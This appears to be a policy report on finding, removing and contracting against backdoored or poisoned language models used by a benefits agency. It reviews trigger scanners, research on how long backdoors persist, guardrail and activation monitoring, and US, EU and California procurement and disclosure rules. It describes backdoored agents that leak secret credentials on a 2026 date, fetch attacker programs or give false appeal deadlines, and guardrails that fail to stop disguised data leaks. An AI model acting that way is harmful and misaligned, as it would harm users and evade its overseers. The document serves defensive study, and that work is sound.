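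Before accepting the assistant, the benefits agency might ask it 10,000 typical questions and check the answers. This would reveal general faults, but the false appeal deadline appears only when a question contains a particular reference code. If one question in a million contains that code, the test has about a 1% chance of including it.

Finding a trigger by guessing is impractical without more information. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. That allows over 30 trillion three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 years.

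The trigger may also be something that hasn't happened yet. In *SilentCall*, the poisoned agent sent out secret credentials only when the date in its instructions was in 2026, so it would have passed any test that used a 2025 date.

Standard benchmarks don't reliably reveal backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* and found that their average benchmark scores were within roughly 2.5% of those of clean versions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. A shift that large could warn a buyer who had a clean version of the same model for comparison, but buyers rarely do.

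Testing the wrong version of a model can also give false reassurance. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the malicious command rarely appeared straight after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format that agents use. It emerged after fine-tuning on clean data. An integrator that tested only the base model could have missed it, so the agency needs tests of the version it will use.

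### Scanning models for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. It prompts the model to reproduce text it has memorised.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
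3. It ranks these strings by signs typical of a trigger, such as the model paying little attention to the rest of the prompt or producing unusually predictable text.
4. It adds the ten highest-ranked strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because fragments often activate the backdoor too.

The researchers tested the method on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier methods.

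Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a fixed-sentence backdoor like the ones in the test. If the scanner misses 12% of these backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%.

The scan provides much less evidence about web poisoning. All the test models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, and a model may not memorise a few hundred web pages among trillions of tokens as strongly as it memorises fine-tuning data. The scan's last step also needs a way to measure the change in behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and neither would be likely to detect a wrong appeal deadline. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an interface, and recommends using it as one part of a broader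 defence.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method trains a public reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ, for a person to investigate. These often include prompts on subjects close to the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess it exactly. The method assumes that the reference model is clean. If both models learned from the same poisoned pages, the difference might disappear.

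Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search, ranking about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced a known bad behaviour. They had added the real trigger to the list, which made the task easier than it would be in a real investigation. Three automated search methods that didn't start with the trigger never found it, and mostly found general ways around the model's safety training.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. The method worked on every ordinary backdoor tested but failed completely against an attacker who knew about it.

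| Study | Models tested | Result | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, up to 14 billion parameters | Detected 41 of 47, with no false alarms | The model's parameters |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Eight backdoored models | Scored 0.40–0.91 out of 1 for ranking relevant prompts first, against 0.17–0.31 by chance | The parameters and a clean reference model |
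| Hughes and colleagues | About 800 backdoored models, 1 billion to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations | The parameters, the behaviour of concern and a list that includes the trigger |
| Khilar | Two families of small models | Found 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors and 0 of 16 from an attacker who adapted | The parameters |

Triggers based on meaning, such as a topic or a future year, are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do so when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

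### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A supplier might offer to train a suspect model further on clean data, but Hu and colleagues' results show that this can achieve little. In their largest model, the attack's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning and had barely changed by the end of reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which backdoors for writing insecure code also survived reinforcement learning aimed at safety.

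Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a language-switching backdoor by different amounts, depending on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a general rule, so a buyer has no basis for specifying how much clean training is enough.

Specialised methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one technique improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. It disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist. Hughes and colleagues instead deleted parts of their models. Deleting half of certain components cut the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 7–10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For a backdoor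 that made answers negative in tone, deleting 90% raised the success rate from 46% to 61–81%.

Adversarial training, which deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour and correct it, can also make backdoors harder to detect, as it did in an experiment cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Nobody can confirm that a backdoor has been removed unless its trigger is known, in which case a supplier can show how the model responds to the trigger before and after the attempt to remove it.

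### Limiting and monitoring the system in use

An agency can reduce the harm a backdoor causes even if it never finds the trigger. For the attack to work, Hu and colleagues' agent had to download a program from the attacker's server. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked the download. The benefits assistant only summarises files and answers questions, so it doesn't need permission to run commands, send messages or change case records.

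A model with restricted permissions can still give wrong information. The integrator could have ordinary software calculate appeal deadlines from the date of a decision, and have the assistant show the relevant passage of the policy manual beside each answer. A caseworker would then have a good chance of noticing a wrong deadline.

Software can also check a model's outputs and proposed actions. *SilentCall* notes that such guardrails need neither the model's parameters nor its training data, so they work with any type of model. But it describes a study by Zhang and Pei in which two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop agents from sending out users' information in requests disguised as ordinary searches. A plausible but wrong deadline is also harder for a monitor to spot than gibberish, because the monitor has to compare it with the rules.

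A host that has the model's parameters can also monitor its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled experiments. The models tested had deliberately planted backdoors, so accuracy could be lower on other models.

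### Notice and rollback

In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), audits of a model's outputs exposed the backdoor only when the auditor knew the trigger, and then simple queries were enough. Such queries work through an interface, so being told quickly about a newly discovered trigger is especially valuable to an agency that has no other access to the model.

The benefits agency could ask for a notice clause that covers:

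- **Content:** the trigger, if known. Otherwise, the subject of the planted text, where it appeared and when.
- **Versions:** every affected model, including fine-tuned versions built on it.
- **Timing:** a fixed number of days after the developer confirms the problem, with an earlier warning if the risk is serious.
- **Supply chain:** a flow-down clause that makes each firm pass the notice on.
- **Confidentiality:** limits on sharing the trigger until users have had time to protect themselves.

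If the notice included the reference code, the agency could search its stored questions for the code and ask the assistant about appeals with and without it. The agency could do neither if the notice only warned of "a data quality issue".

The agency also needs a way to stop using the affected model. Rolling back to an earlier version works if the poison came from a recent change, such as a new fine-tuning dataset, but not if the earlier version was trained on the same poisoned pre-training data. The agency should check the bill of materials for both versions before it switches. If no clean version exists, the agency needs a different model or a manual procedure, such as having caseworkers search the policy manual.

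The host of an open-weight model can keep a copy of each version. If a model is available only through an interface, the provider decides how long old versions stay available, so the contract should set a minimum period and require notice of any change. In both cases, the agency should test the fallback before an emergency, because instructions written for one model may not work well with another.

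### What each type of access allows

| Evidence or measure | Interface only | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the filters | Relies on the developer or an assessor | Relies on the developer or an assessor | Outsiders can inspect the data and rerun published filters |
| Searching for a reported page | Only the developer can do it | Only the developer can do it | Anyone with enough storage and skill can do it |
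| Scanning for an unknown trigger | Only the provider can use methods that need the parameters | Possible, with the limits described above | Possible, and testers can look for suspected triggers in the data |
| Testing for a known trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Further training or removal | Only if the provider offers it | Possible, but success is uncertain | Possible, including retraining without the poisoned pages |
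| Limited permissions and output monitoring | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rollback | Depends on the provider | Possible with a saved copy | Possible with a saved copy |

An agency that prefers a closed model can ask the developer to scan it for backdoors and report the results. The report should include the exact version scanned and how often the same scanner found harmless backdoors that the developer had planted in models of similar size. Without that detection rate, the agency can't tell whether a clean result means that the model has no backdoors or that the scanner doesn't work on models that large.

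## What United States procurement rules require

The benefits agency can't insist on a data card, a search of the developer's records or prompt notice of a problem unless a rule or a contract gives it that right. Federal rules on buying AI have concentrated on other concerns, mainly protecting the government's own data and keeping political bias out of models. Defence legislation mentions data poisoning, and a California law requires developers to publish some facts about their training data whether or not they sell to the government.

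### What OMB tells agencies to request

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, replaced M-24-18 as the general policy for buying AI. Its main rule about training requires contracts to permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. In the benefits agency example, this would keep case files out of the developer's next model, but it wouldn't help the agency find out what data the current model was trained on.

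M-25-22 also directs agencies to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. This is a weak safeguard against data poisoning, because an American developer that trains on Common Crawl's archives is using web pages from all over the world, and an attacker could have written any of them.

M-26-04, from December 2025, comes closer to the subject. It carries out an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. At a minimum, agencies must request four things from suppliers:

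- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for the people who will use the model
- a way for those people to report bad outputs

A model card describes a model, a system card describes the whole product, and a data card describes a dataset. Only the data card is mainly about where data came from, and a supplier can comply with the memorandum without providing one. The memorandum asks for documents like the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the training data as a "proprietary mix". An agency worried about data poisoning should therefore explicitly request a data card and list the facts it wants, such as sources, collection dates and filtering steps.

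The executive order also directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. A developer could argue that its list of data sources is just as sensitive. Agencies also cannot get this information from the government's software attestation form, which never covered training data and has been optional since M-26-05.

### How the GSA clause changed

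The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, and in 2026 it wrote a standard AI clause for them, numbered 552.239-7001. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March and covered all AI systems. GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) and took comments until 3 August. It received more than 75 comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

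GSA issued the final text of the AI clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use deviation text immediately and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date. They may also add it to existing contracts, with "appropriate consideration". The AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but the upcoming rulemaking could change it.

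| Subject | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Firms covered besides the contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
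| Evidence of their compliance | No attestation specified | Flow-down clauses or attestations | Flow-down clauses, attestations and documented due diligence |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Tests of ownership and control, with incidental foreign components allowed | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models |
| Political content | No intentional partisan judgments in outputs | No intentional partisan judgments, including through training data selection | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
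| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June draft came closest to regulating the choice of training data. It barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through methods such as "training data selection", fine-tuning and system prompts (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

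That ban would have done little about poisoning because it covered only what a contractor did on purpose. A developer whose crawler accidentally picked up articles from the Pravda network would not have broken it. The ban might also have discouraged useful filtering, because blocking a propaganda network's websites is a form of training data selection, and anyone who agreed with the articles could have called it partisan.

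GSA dropped the ban after several commenters objected to the principles behind it. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change, which she thought reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request. The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found unclear and somewhat alarming.

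The wording that replaced the ban may help the buyer of a poisoned model slightly more. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it prioritises accuracy when users ask for facts. An agency could argue that training on web data without checking it for planted pages falls short of reasonable efforts. Nobody has tested this argument, and it would be hard to make against an integrator that had no part in the training.

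### Government data and training data

Most of the clause protects the data that an agency puts into a model and the answers it gets back. Under the March draft, the government owned both. Suppliers could not train on them for other customers, had to limit their staff's access to them, and had to delete them when the contract ended. Suppliers also had to protect this data from "unauthorized alteration, or corruption".

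That last duty would cover tampering with the policy manual from which the benefits assistant retrieves passages, but not the false appeal deadline on the advice page, which never belonged to the government.

The March draft mentions neither data poisoning nor the origin of training data. Will's account of the final clause and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, mention no duty to document where training data came from or to check it for malicious content. An agency that wants either requirement should write it into its own order.

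The drafts gave agencies some rights to information. The March version would have required contractors to provide "existing commercial documentation" on request, including system cards, known limitations, and anything else the government needed to assess the system's risks. An agency could have cited that last item to ask about data poisoning. But because the requirement covered only existing documentation, a developer with no written record of its data sources would have had nothing to hand over.

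The June draft also exempted proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Letson and colleagues. Many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so a contractor could have used this exemption to refuse a request for a list of datasets. An assessor might still have been able to inspect the data confidentially, but only if the developer agreed.

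An agency may have a stronger claim to fine-tuning data. Under the March draft, the government owned any customised model a supplier developed specifically for it, along with "any related work product". If the integrator wrote several thousand case summaries to adapt the assistant, the agency could reasonably claim them and have its own staff inspect them. A dataset the integrator bought ready-made might not qualify.

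The March draft also required that any system that retrieves documents show its sources, with links and relevant excerpts. These show where an answer came from rather than what the model learned in training, but they would give caseworkers the policy passages they need to notice a wrong deadline.

### What happens when someone discovers a problem

The final clause requires a contractor to report within seven days a material change that makes a model's outputs materially more biased, less truthful or less safe. This would help if a new version of the benefits assistant started giving wrong deadlines and the integrator noticed. But if the model was poisoned before the agency bought it, the later discovery that the advice site is a fraud doesn't change the model, so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

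A contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A planted page in the pre-training data isn't clearly a violation, because the clause apparently contains no commitment about that data. The notice terms in the previous section would cover this case, since they apply when the developer confirms a problem, whatever its cause.

The rights to test and suspend a model are more useful. The government can run automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance issues. If the agency learned the reference code that triggers the false deadline, it could test the assistant and suspend its use that day without proving that anyone had broken a promise.

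The drafts let the government keep its test questions secret. BSA, a software trade group, wanted widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Suppliers can fairly object to secrecy in general quality tests, because they can't fix a fault that nobody will describe. But secrecy is useful when an agency is looking for a backdoor, because a supplier that knew the test questions could train the model to pass them and leave similar triggers untouched.

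Both drafts also gave agencies time to compare an old model with its replacement. Under the March version, contractors had to make reasonable efforts to offer access to both models for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. An agency could use that time to repeat its tests and ask for an updated bill of materials.

### Why integrators objected

Trade associations complained that GSA's proposed clause put requirements on the wrong firms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that several requirements assumed the contractor owned and ran the model. Most contractors only integrate or use a model, so they generally can't guarantee that it is neutral, stop the provider's staff from reviewing content, or make the provider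 reveal the model's intermediate steps.

One example was a June requirement to certify, within 30 days of award, whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. The coalition said commercial providers don't usually share this information with customers. The clause also overrode the contractor's commercial agreements, but this gave integrators no power to get information from developers. The coalition argued that the override only made integrators liable for things they couldn't control.

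This objection is sound, even though the associations' members would benefit from lighter obligations. It applies even more strongly to training data, because an integrator that never saw the data would add no evidence by signing a statement about it.

The coalition proposed that contractors be required to make only commercially reasonable efforts to get information from model providers. It also proposed a safe harbour that would protect a contractor from liability if it failed to comply because the provider refused to cooperate.

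A reasonable-efforts standard would suit provenance well. A full safe harbour would be riskier for the agency, because a developer could excuse everyone in the chain by refusing to answer, and the agency would bear the loss. A better term would require the integrator to ask the developer specific questions, pass on the answers unaltered and report any refusal, all of which it can do honestly without having built the model. When a developer sells directly to the government, the objection that the contractor did not build the model does not apply.

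GSA accepted part of the criticism. It removed the definitions of the four supply chain roles and limited flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Neither Will nor the Wiley alert reports a safe harbour like the one the coalition wanted.

### Who falls outside the flow-down clause

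A flow-down clause works only if every firm in the chain accepts it. If one firm refuses the term, or got the model under a public licence that nobody negotiated, the obligation stops there.

The October clause also excludes any firm that doesn't handle government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a subcontractor is a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The cloud host in the benefits agency example would qualify because it runs the assistant on case files. A developer that only gave the host a copy of the model would not qualify, even though it knows far more than anyone else about the training data.

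Nvidia had argued for this result, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle makes sense for a clause protecting case files, since a developer that never sees them can't leak them. For poisoning, it puts the obligation on the wrong firm, because the risk comes from how the model was made. A provenance requirement would need a separate flow-down clause that applied to the model's developer.

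Subcontractor attestations under the clause have the same limit. A contractor can use them to help show that other firms meet the clause's requirements, but those requirements mainly concern government data. A cloud host could truthfully attest that it meets them all without knowing any of the sources of the base model's training data.

GSA would also have to justify a standard certification about training data before adding one. According to Koses, its regulations can require a certification from a contractor only if a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1304, allows it. The statute allows a certification if another law specifically imposes it or if the head of the agency approves a written justification.

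### Open-weight and fully open models

The March draft banned foreign AI systems and any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) objected that even American companies use training data and open-source components from abroad. If training data counted as a component, the ban could have excluded almost every model trained on the web.

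In June, GSA replaced the ban with tests of who controls a model and whether a foreign government could force disclosure or interfere. Incidental foreign components became acceptable if they introduced no security risk or improper foreign control. These tests address pressure on the supplier, which is a different problem from an outsider posting a web page for the supplier's crawler to collect.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still worried that open-source AI might be excluded, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), which represents government service contractors, called the flow-down obligations for open-weight developers unworkable. ACT (2026), an association of app developers, asked GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that don't host services.

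These objections have a practical basis. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that an integrator has used it in a government product. They also have no customer contract in which to accept new terms. Limiting flow-down to firms that handle government data largely solved this problem, but GSA kept a distinction between types of open model.

The October clause defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets, including those used for training, validation and testing, are all public for inspection. Contractors don't have to pass down foreign-control requirements for fully open models or other open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

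This exception gives developers a small reward for publishing their training data, but only where foreign control is an issue. It would make little difference to an American developer such as Ai2, whose Olmo 3 models come with their full training dataset. The exception also does not require anyone to inspect the data. A foreign developer could publish a dataset containing the false appeal deadline and still qualify. The agency would be allowed to search the 5 trillion tokens, but it would have no particular reason to look for the page with that deadline.

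For an agency choosing a model, GSA's definition of "fully open" may be more useful than the exception. The agency can ask bidders whether their base model meets the definition, and anyone can check a bidder's claim that it does by trying to download the data.

### What defence law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 goes further than the civilian rules because it treats attacks on AI as a security problem. Section 1512 gives the Pentagon 180 days from the Act's passage in December 2025 to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks.

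Section 1513 matters more to suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, which must address supply chain risks, including data poisoning. The section covers the data used to develop a system as well as its code and parameters. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, and to apply to contractors through defence procurement rules.

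Both sections are instructions to the Pentagon. A supplier has no new duty until the department puts one into a regulation or contract, so an agency can't cite section 1513 to demand a developer's records. But it can use the section as a precedent for treating poisoned data as a procurement risk.

The existing certification's 110 requirements were designed to keep intruders out of contractors' networks, so building on it would help against someone who broke in and altered a dataset after collection. But a developer could meet all 110 and still download the page with the false appeal deadline, because its own crawler would fetch the page through an authorised connection. To deal with planted web pages, the framework would need to add requirements such as records of each page's address and collection date, or tests of the filters on planted documents.

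The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to negotiate access to training records or have an assessor test the filters. The schedule would work better if developers prepared this evidence before release and every defence customer could use the same file.

### The Army's retreat from AI bills of materials

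In 2023, the Army considered a stricter approach. Young Bang, then a senior acquisition official, said the Army was looking at asking contractors for AI bills of materials so that it could assess the risks of algorithms it hadn't built. Companies feared that such a list would reveal their intellectual property and let others reverse-engineer their products.

By 2024, the Army had moved to a shorter summary card, which Bang compared to a baseball card, with basic facts about an algorithm and its intended use. Companies found this less threatening, but such a card would not help much after an attack because it would leave out the names and hashes of the datasets.

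OMB's M-26-04 later adopted a similar compromise for civilian agencies by also accepting a short card. The Army's experience suggests that a single buyer will struggle to sustain a demand for full disclosure on its own. Suppliers might still agree to keep detailed records privately and search them on request, which would reveal much less.

### California's training data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law is not a procurement rule. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, and also applies to firms that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning it.

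The summary must cover twelve subjects. Several are about copyright, licensing and personal information, but others could help an agency investigate poisoning:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the types of data and the approximate number of data points
- any cleaning, processing or other modification by the developer
- the period in which the data was collected, and whether collection continues
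- the dates when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The collection period would help rule out campaigns that began after it ended. The list doesn't include any search for malicious content. The law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer can describe its sources as publicly available web pages without naming any sites.

The law also exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes that are available only to a federal body. It might not cover an assistant that only an agency's caseworkers can use, because it applies to systems for the public. The agency could still read the summary for the base model if the developer offers that model to the public.

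Large developers' early summaries mostly described broad categories, such as public web data, licensed data and synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. Vague summaries may therefore pose little risk to developers until a court or the state's attorney general decides how much detail is enough.

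xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That was a preliminary decision and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

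Even if xAI ultimately won its case, agencies could still ask developers for the same facts. The case is about what a state can force every developer to publish. A public buyer can make disclosure a condition of a contract and keep the answers confidential, and a developer that objects can choose not to bid. Agencies could start with AB 2013's twelve subjects, because developers that serve Californians should already have the answers.

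## What Europe, the United Kingdom, Australia and others ask of suppliers

Like California, the European Union makes developers publish a summary of their training data, but it also gives them a template and can fine those that don't comply. The summary is one of several duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Another part of the Act explicitly mentions data poisoning, but the EU has postponed that part until at least December 2027. The UK, Australia and their partners rely mostly on voluntary guidance. The UK's code recommends the records that would help a buyer most after an attack.

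### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and also covers free and open-source models, although the Act exempts many of them from other documentation requirements.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not the documents that a system retrieves while answering questions. It has three sections:

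- **General information:** the developer, the model, any earlier model it modifies, the latest date of data collection, and the types, languages and approximate amount of data
- **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else
- **Data processing:** how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

The amounts are very approximate. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so Beam would fall in the same range as a model trained on ten times as much data. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these ranges over the precise figures on size and composition that the group had proposed. The Commission chose ranges to protect trade secrets, and for the same reason it doesn't require developers to reveal how much of each source they used.

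The Commission hopes the summaries will help people enforce copyright and data protection rights, check for discrimination, do research and compare products. It does not list security as a purpose. The section on illegal content would not normally cover a poisoned web page that gives the wrong deadline for a benefit appeal, because such a page is not usually illegal. A developer could therefore complete every field honestly without having looked for poisoned data.

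### Which datasets and websites developers must name

A developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training. For smaller public datasets, a general description is enough. If a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, its developer could leave any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed, which is more than the training set of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. A developer has to name a private dataset from a third party only if its use is already public knowledge.

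The rules for web pages are more detailed. A developer that crawls the web must name its crawler, give the collection period, and list the 10% of domains from which it took the most content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The volunteer-run site in the benefits agency example would probably be too small to make the top 10%, so it wouldn't be on the list. The list also covers only pages the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. If the false page arrived through Common Crawl, the developer would report Common Crawl as a public dataset and wouldn't have to list any of the sites in it. A malicious repository on GitHub would be just as hard to spot, because the list would show only "github.com". But a large propaganda operation such as the Pravda network might have sites big enough to appear, so a complete list could expose attacks that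 rely on volume.

For domains that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a particular site. This is voluntary and mainly meant for copyright holders. The benefits agency would need the same information if someone exposed the advice site as a fraud. It could require developers to provide it by contract, and a developer that already does so for copyright holders would have little basis for calling this impractical.

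The template is more useful for synthetic data because developers must name any base models on the market that they used to generate it. A buyer worried about the hidden traits that Cloud and colleagues studied can then check whether the generating model shares a base with the one it is buying. But developers don't have to report models used only to "clean or enrich" data. A developer might put rephrased web pages in that category, so a buyer should ask about rephrasing separately.

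A buyer would still learn little from a longer list of sources about how the developer chose and filtered its data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these laws won't make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems stay hidden. Filtering is the most important of those practices for poisoning, and the template has no field for how well a developer's filters catch planted text.

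### What a buyer can learn from published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI names only one public dataset in it, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which releases it used. Where the template calls for a list of domains, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". The summary mentions filtering for quality and safety several times but doesn't mention poisoning.

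The dates are also hard to use. OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names GPTBot as its only crawler. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the period presumably includes something besides GPTBot's visits, but the summary doesn't identify it. A 13-year range would rule out almost no known campaign. The end date is more useful, because OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which suggests that a campaign starting in October could not have affected the original model. But the same disclosures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so an agency using a later release should ask whether that date still holds.

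The summary is more specific about synthetic data. OpenAI generated some of it with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. That makes hidden transfer that depends on a shared base model less likely, at least from those three models. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it doesn't name. Planted text could also enter through user conversations, since anyone can open an account and OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

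Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a shorter crawling period of 28 months, which would rule out more of the older campaigns.

The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) produced the summary for Apertus 1.5, a family of fully open models. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that the summary discloses the use of crawlers but gives no details about them. The omission matters less than it would for a closed model, because a buyer with enough storage and skill can search Apertus's training data.

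The same group grades every summary it can find. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. An evaluator scores up to 242 items, such as whether the developer gave a contact address, and a second person verifies the scores. More important items carry more weight. Each summary receives two grades from A to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to act on the information.

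AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists Apertus 1.5 with a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra with a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 with a C and a D+. Most of the top grades belong to smaller developers, several of which publish their training data anyway.

A high grade is not evidence that the data is safe. Bria AI, which makes image generators, got an A for usefulness in the first round of grading. It trained only on licensed data, so the template required it to disclose relatively little. The evaluators also worked from the summaries, not the training data, so they couldn't have noticed a source that a developer left out.

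### Whether anyone checks the summaries

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU's rules for base models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, a year after they took effect. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for developers with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest ones.

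Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may omit information they can't recover despite their best efforts, provided they explain the gaps. An agency that uses one of these models may therefore have to wait for a summary, and may never get a complete one.

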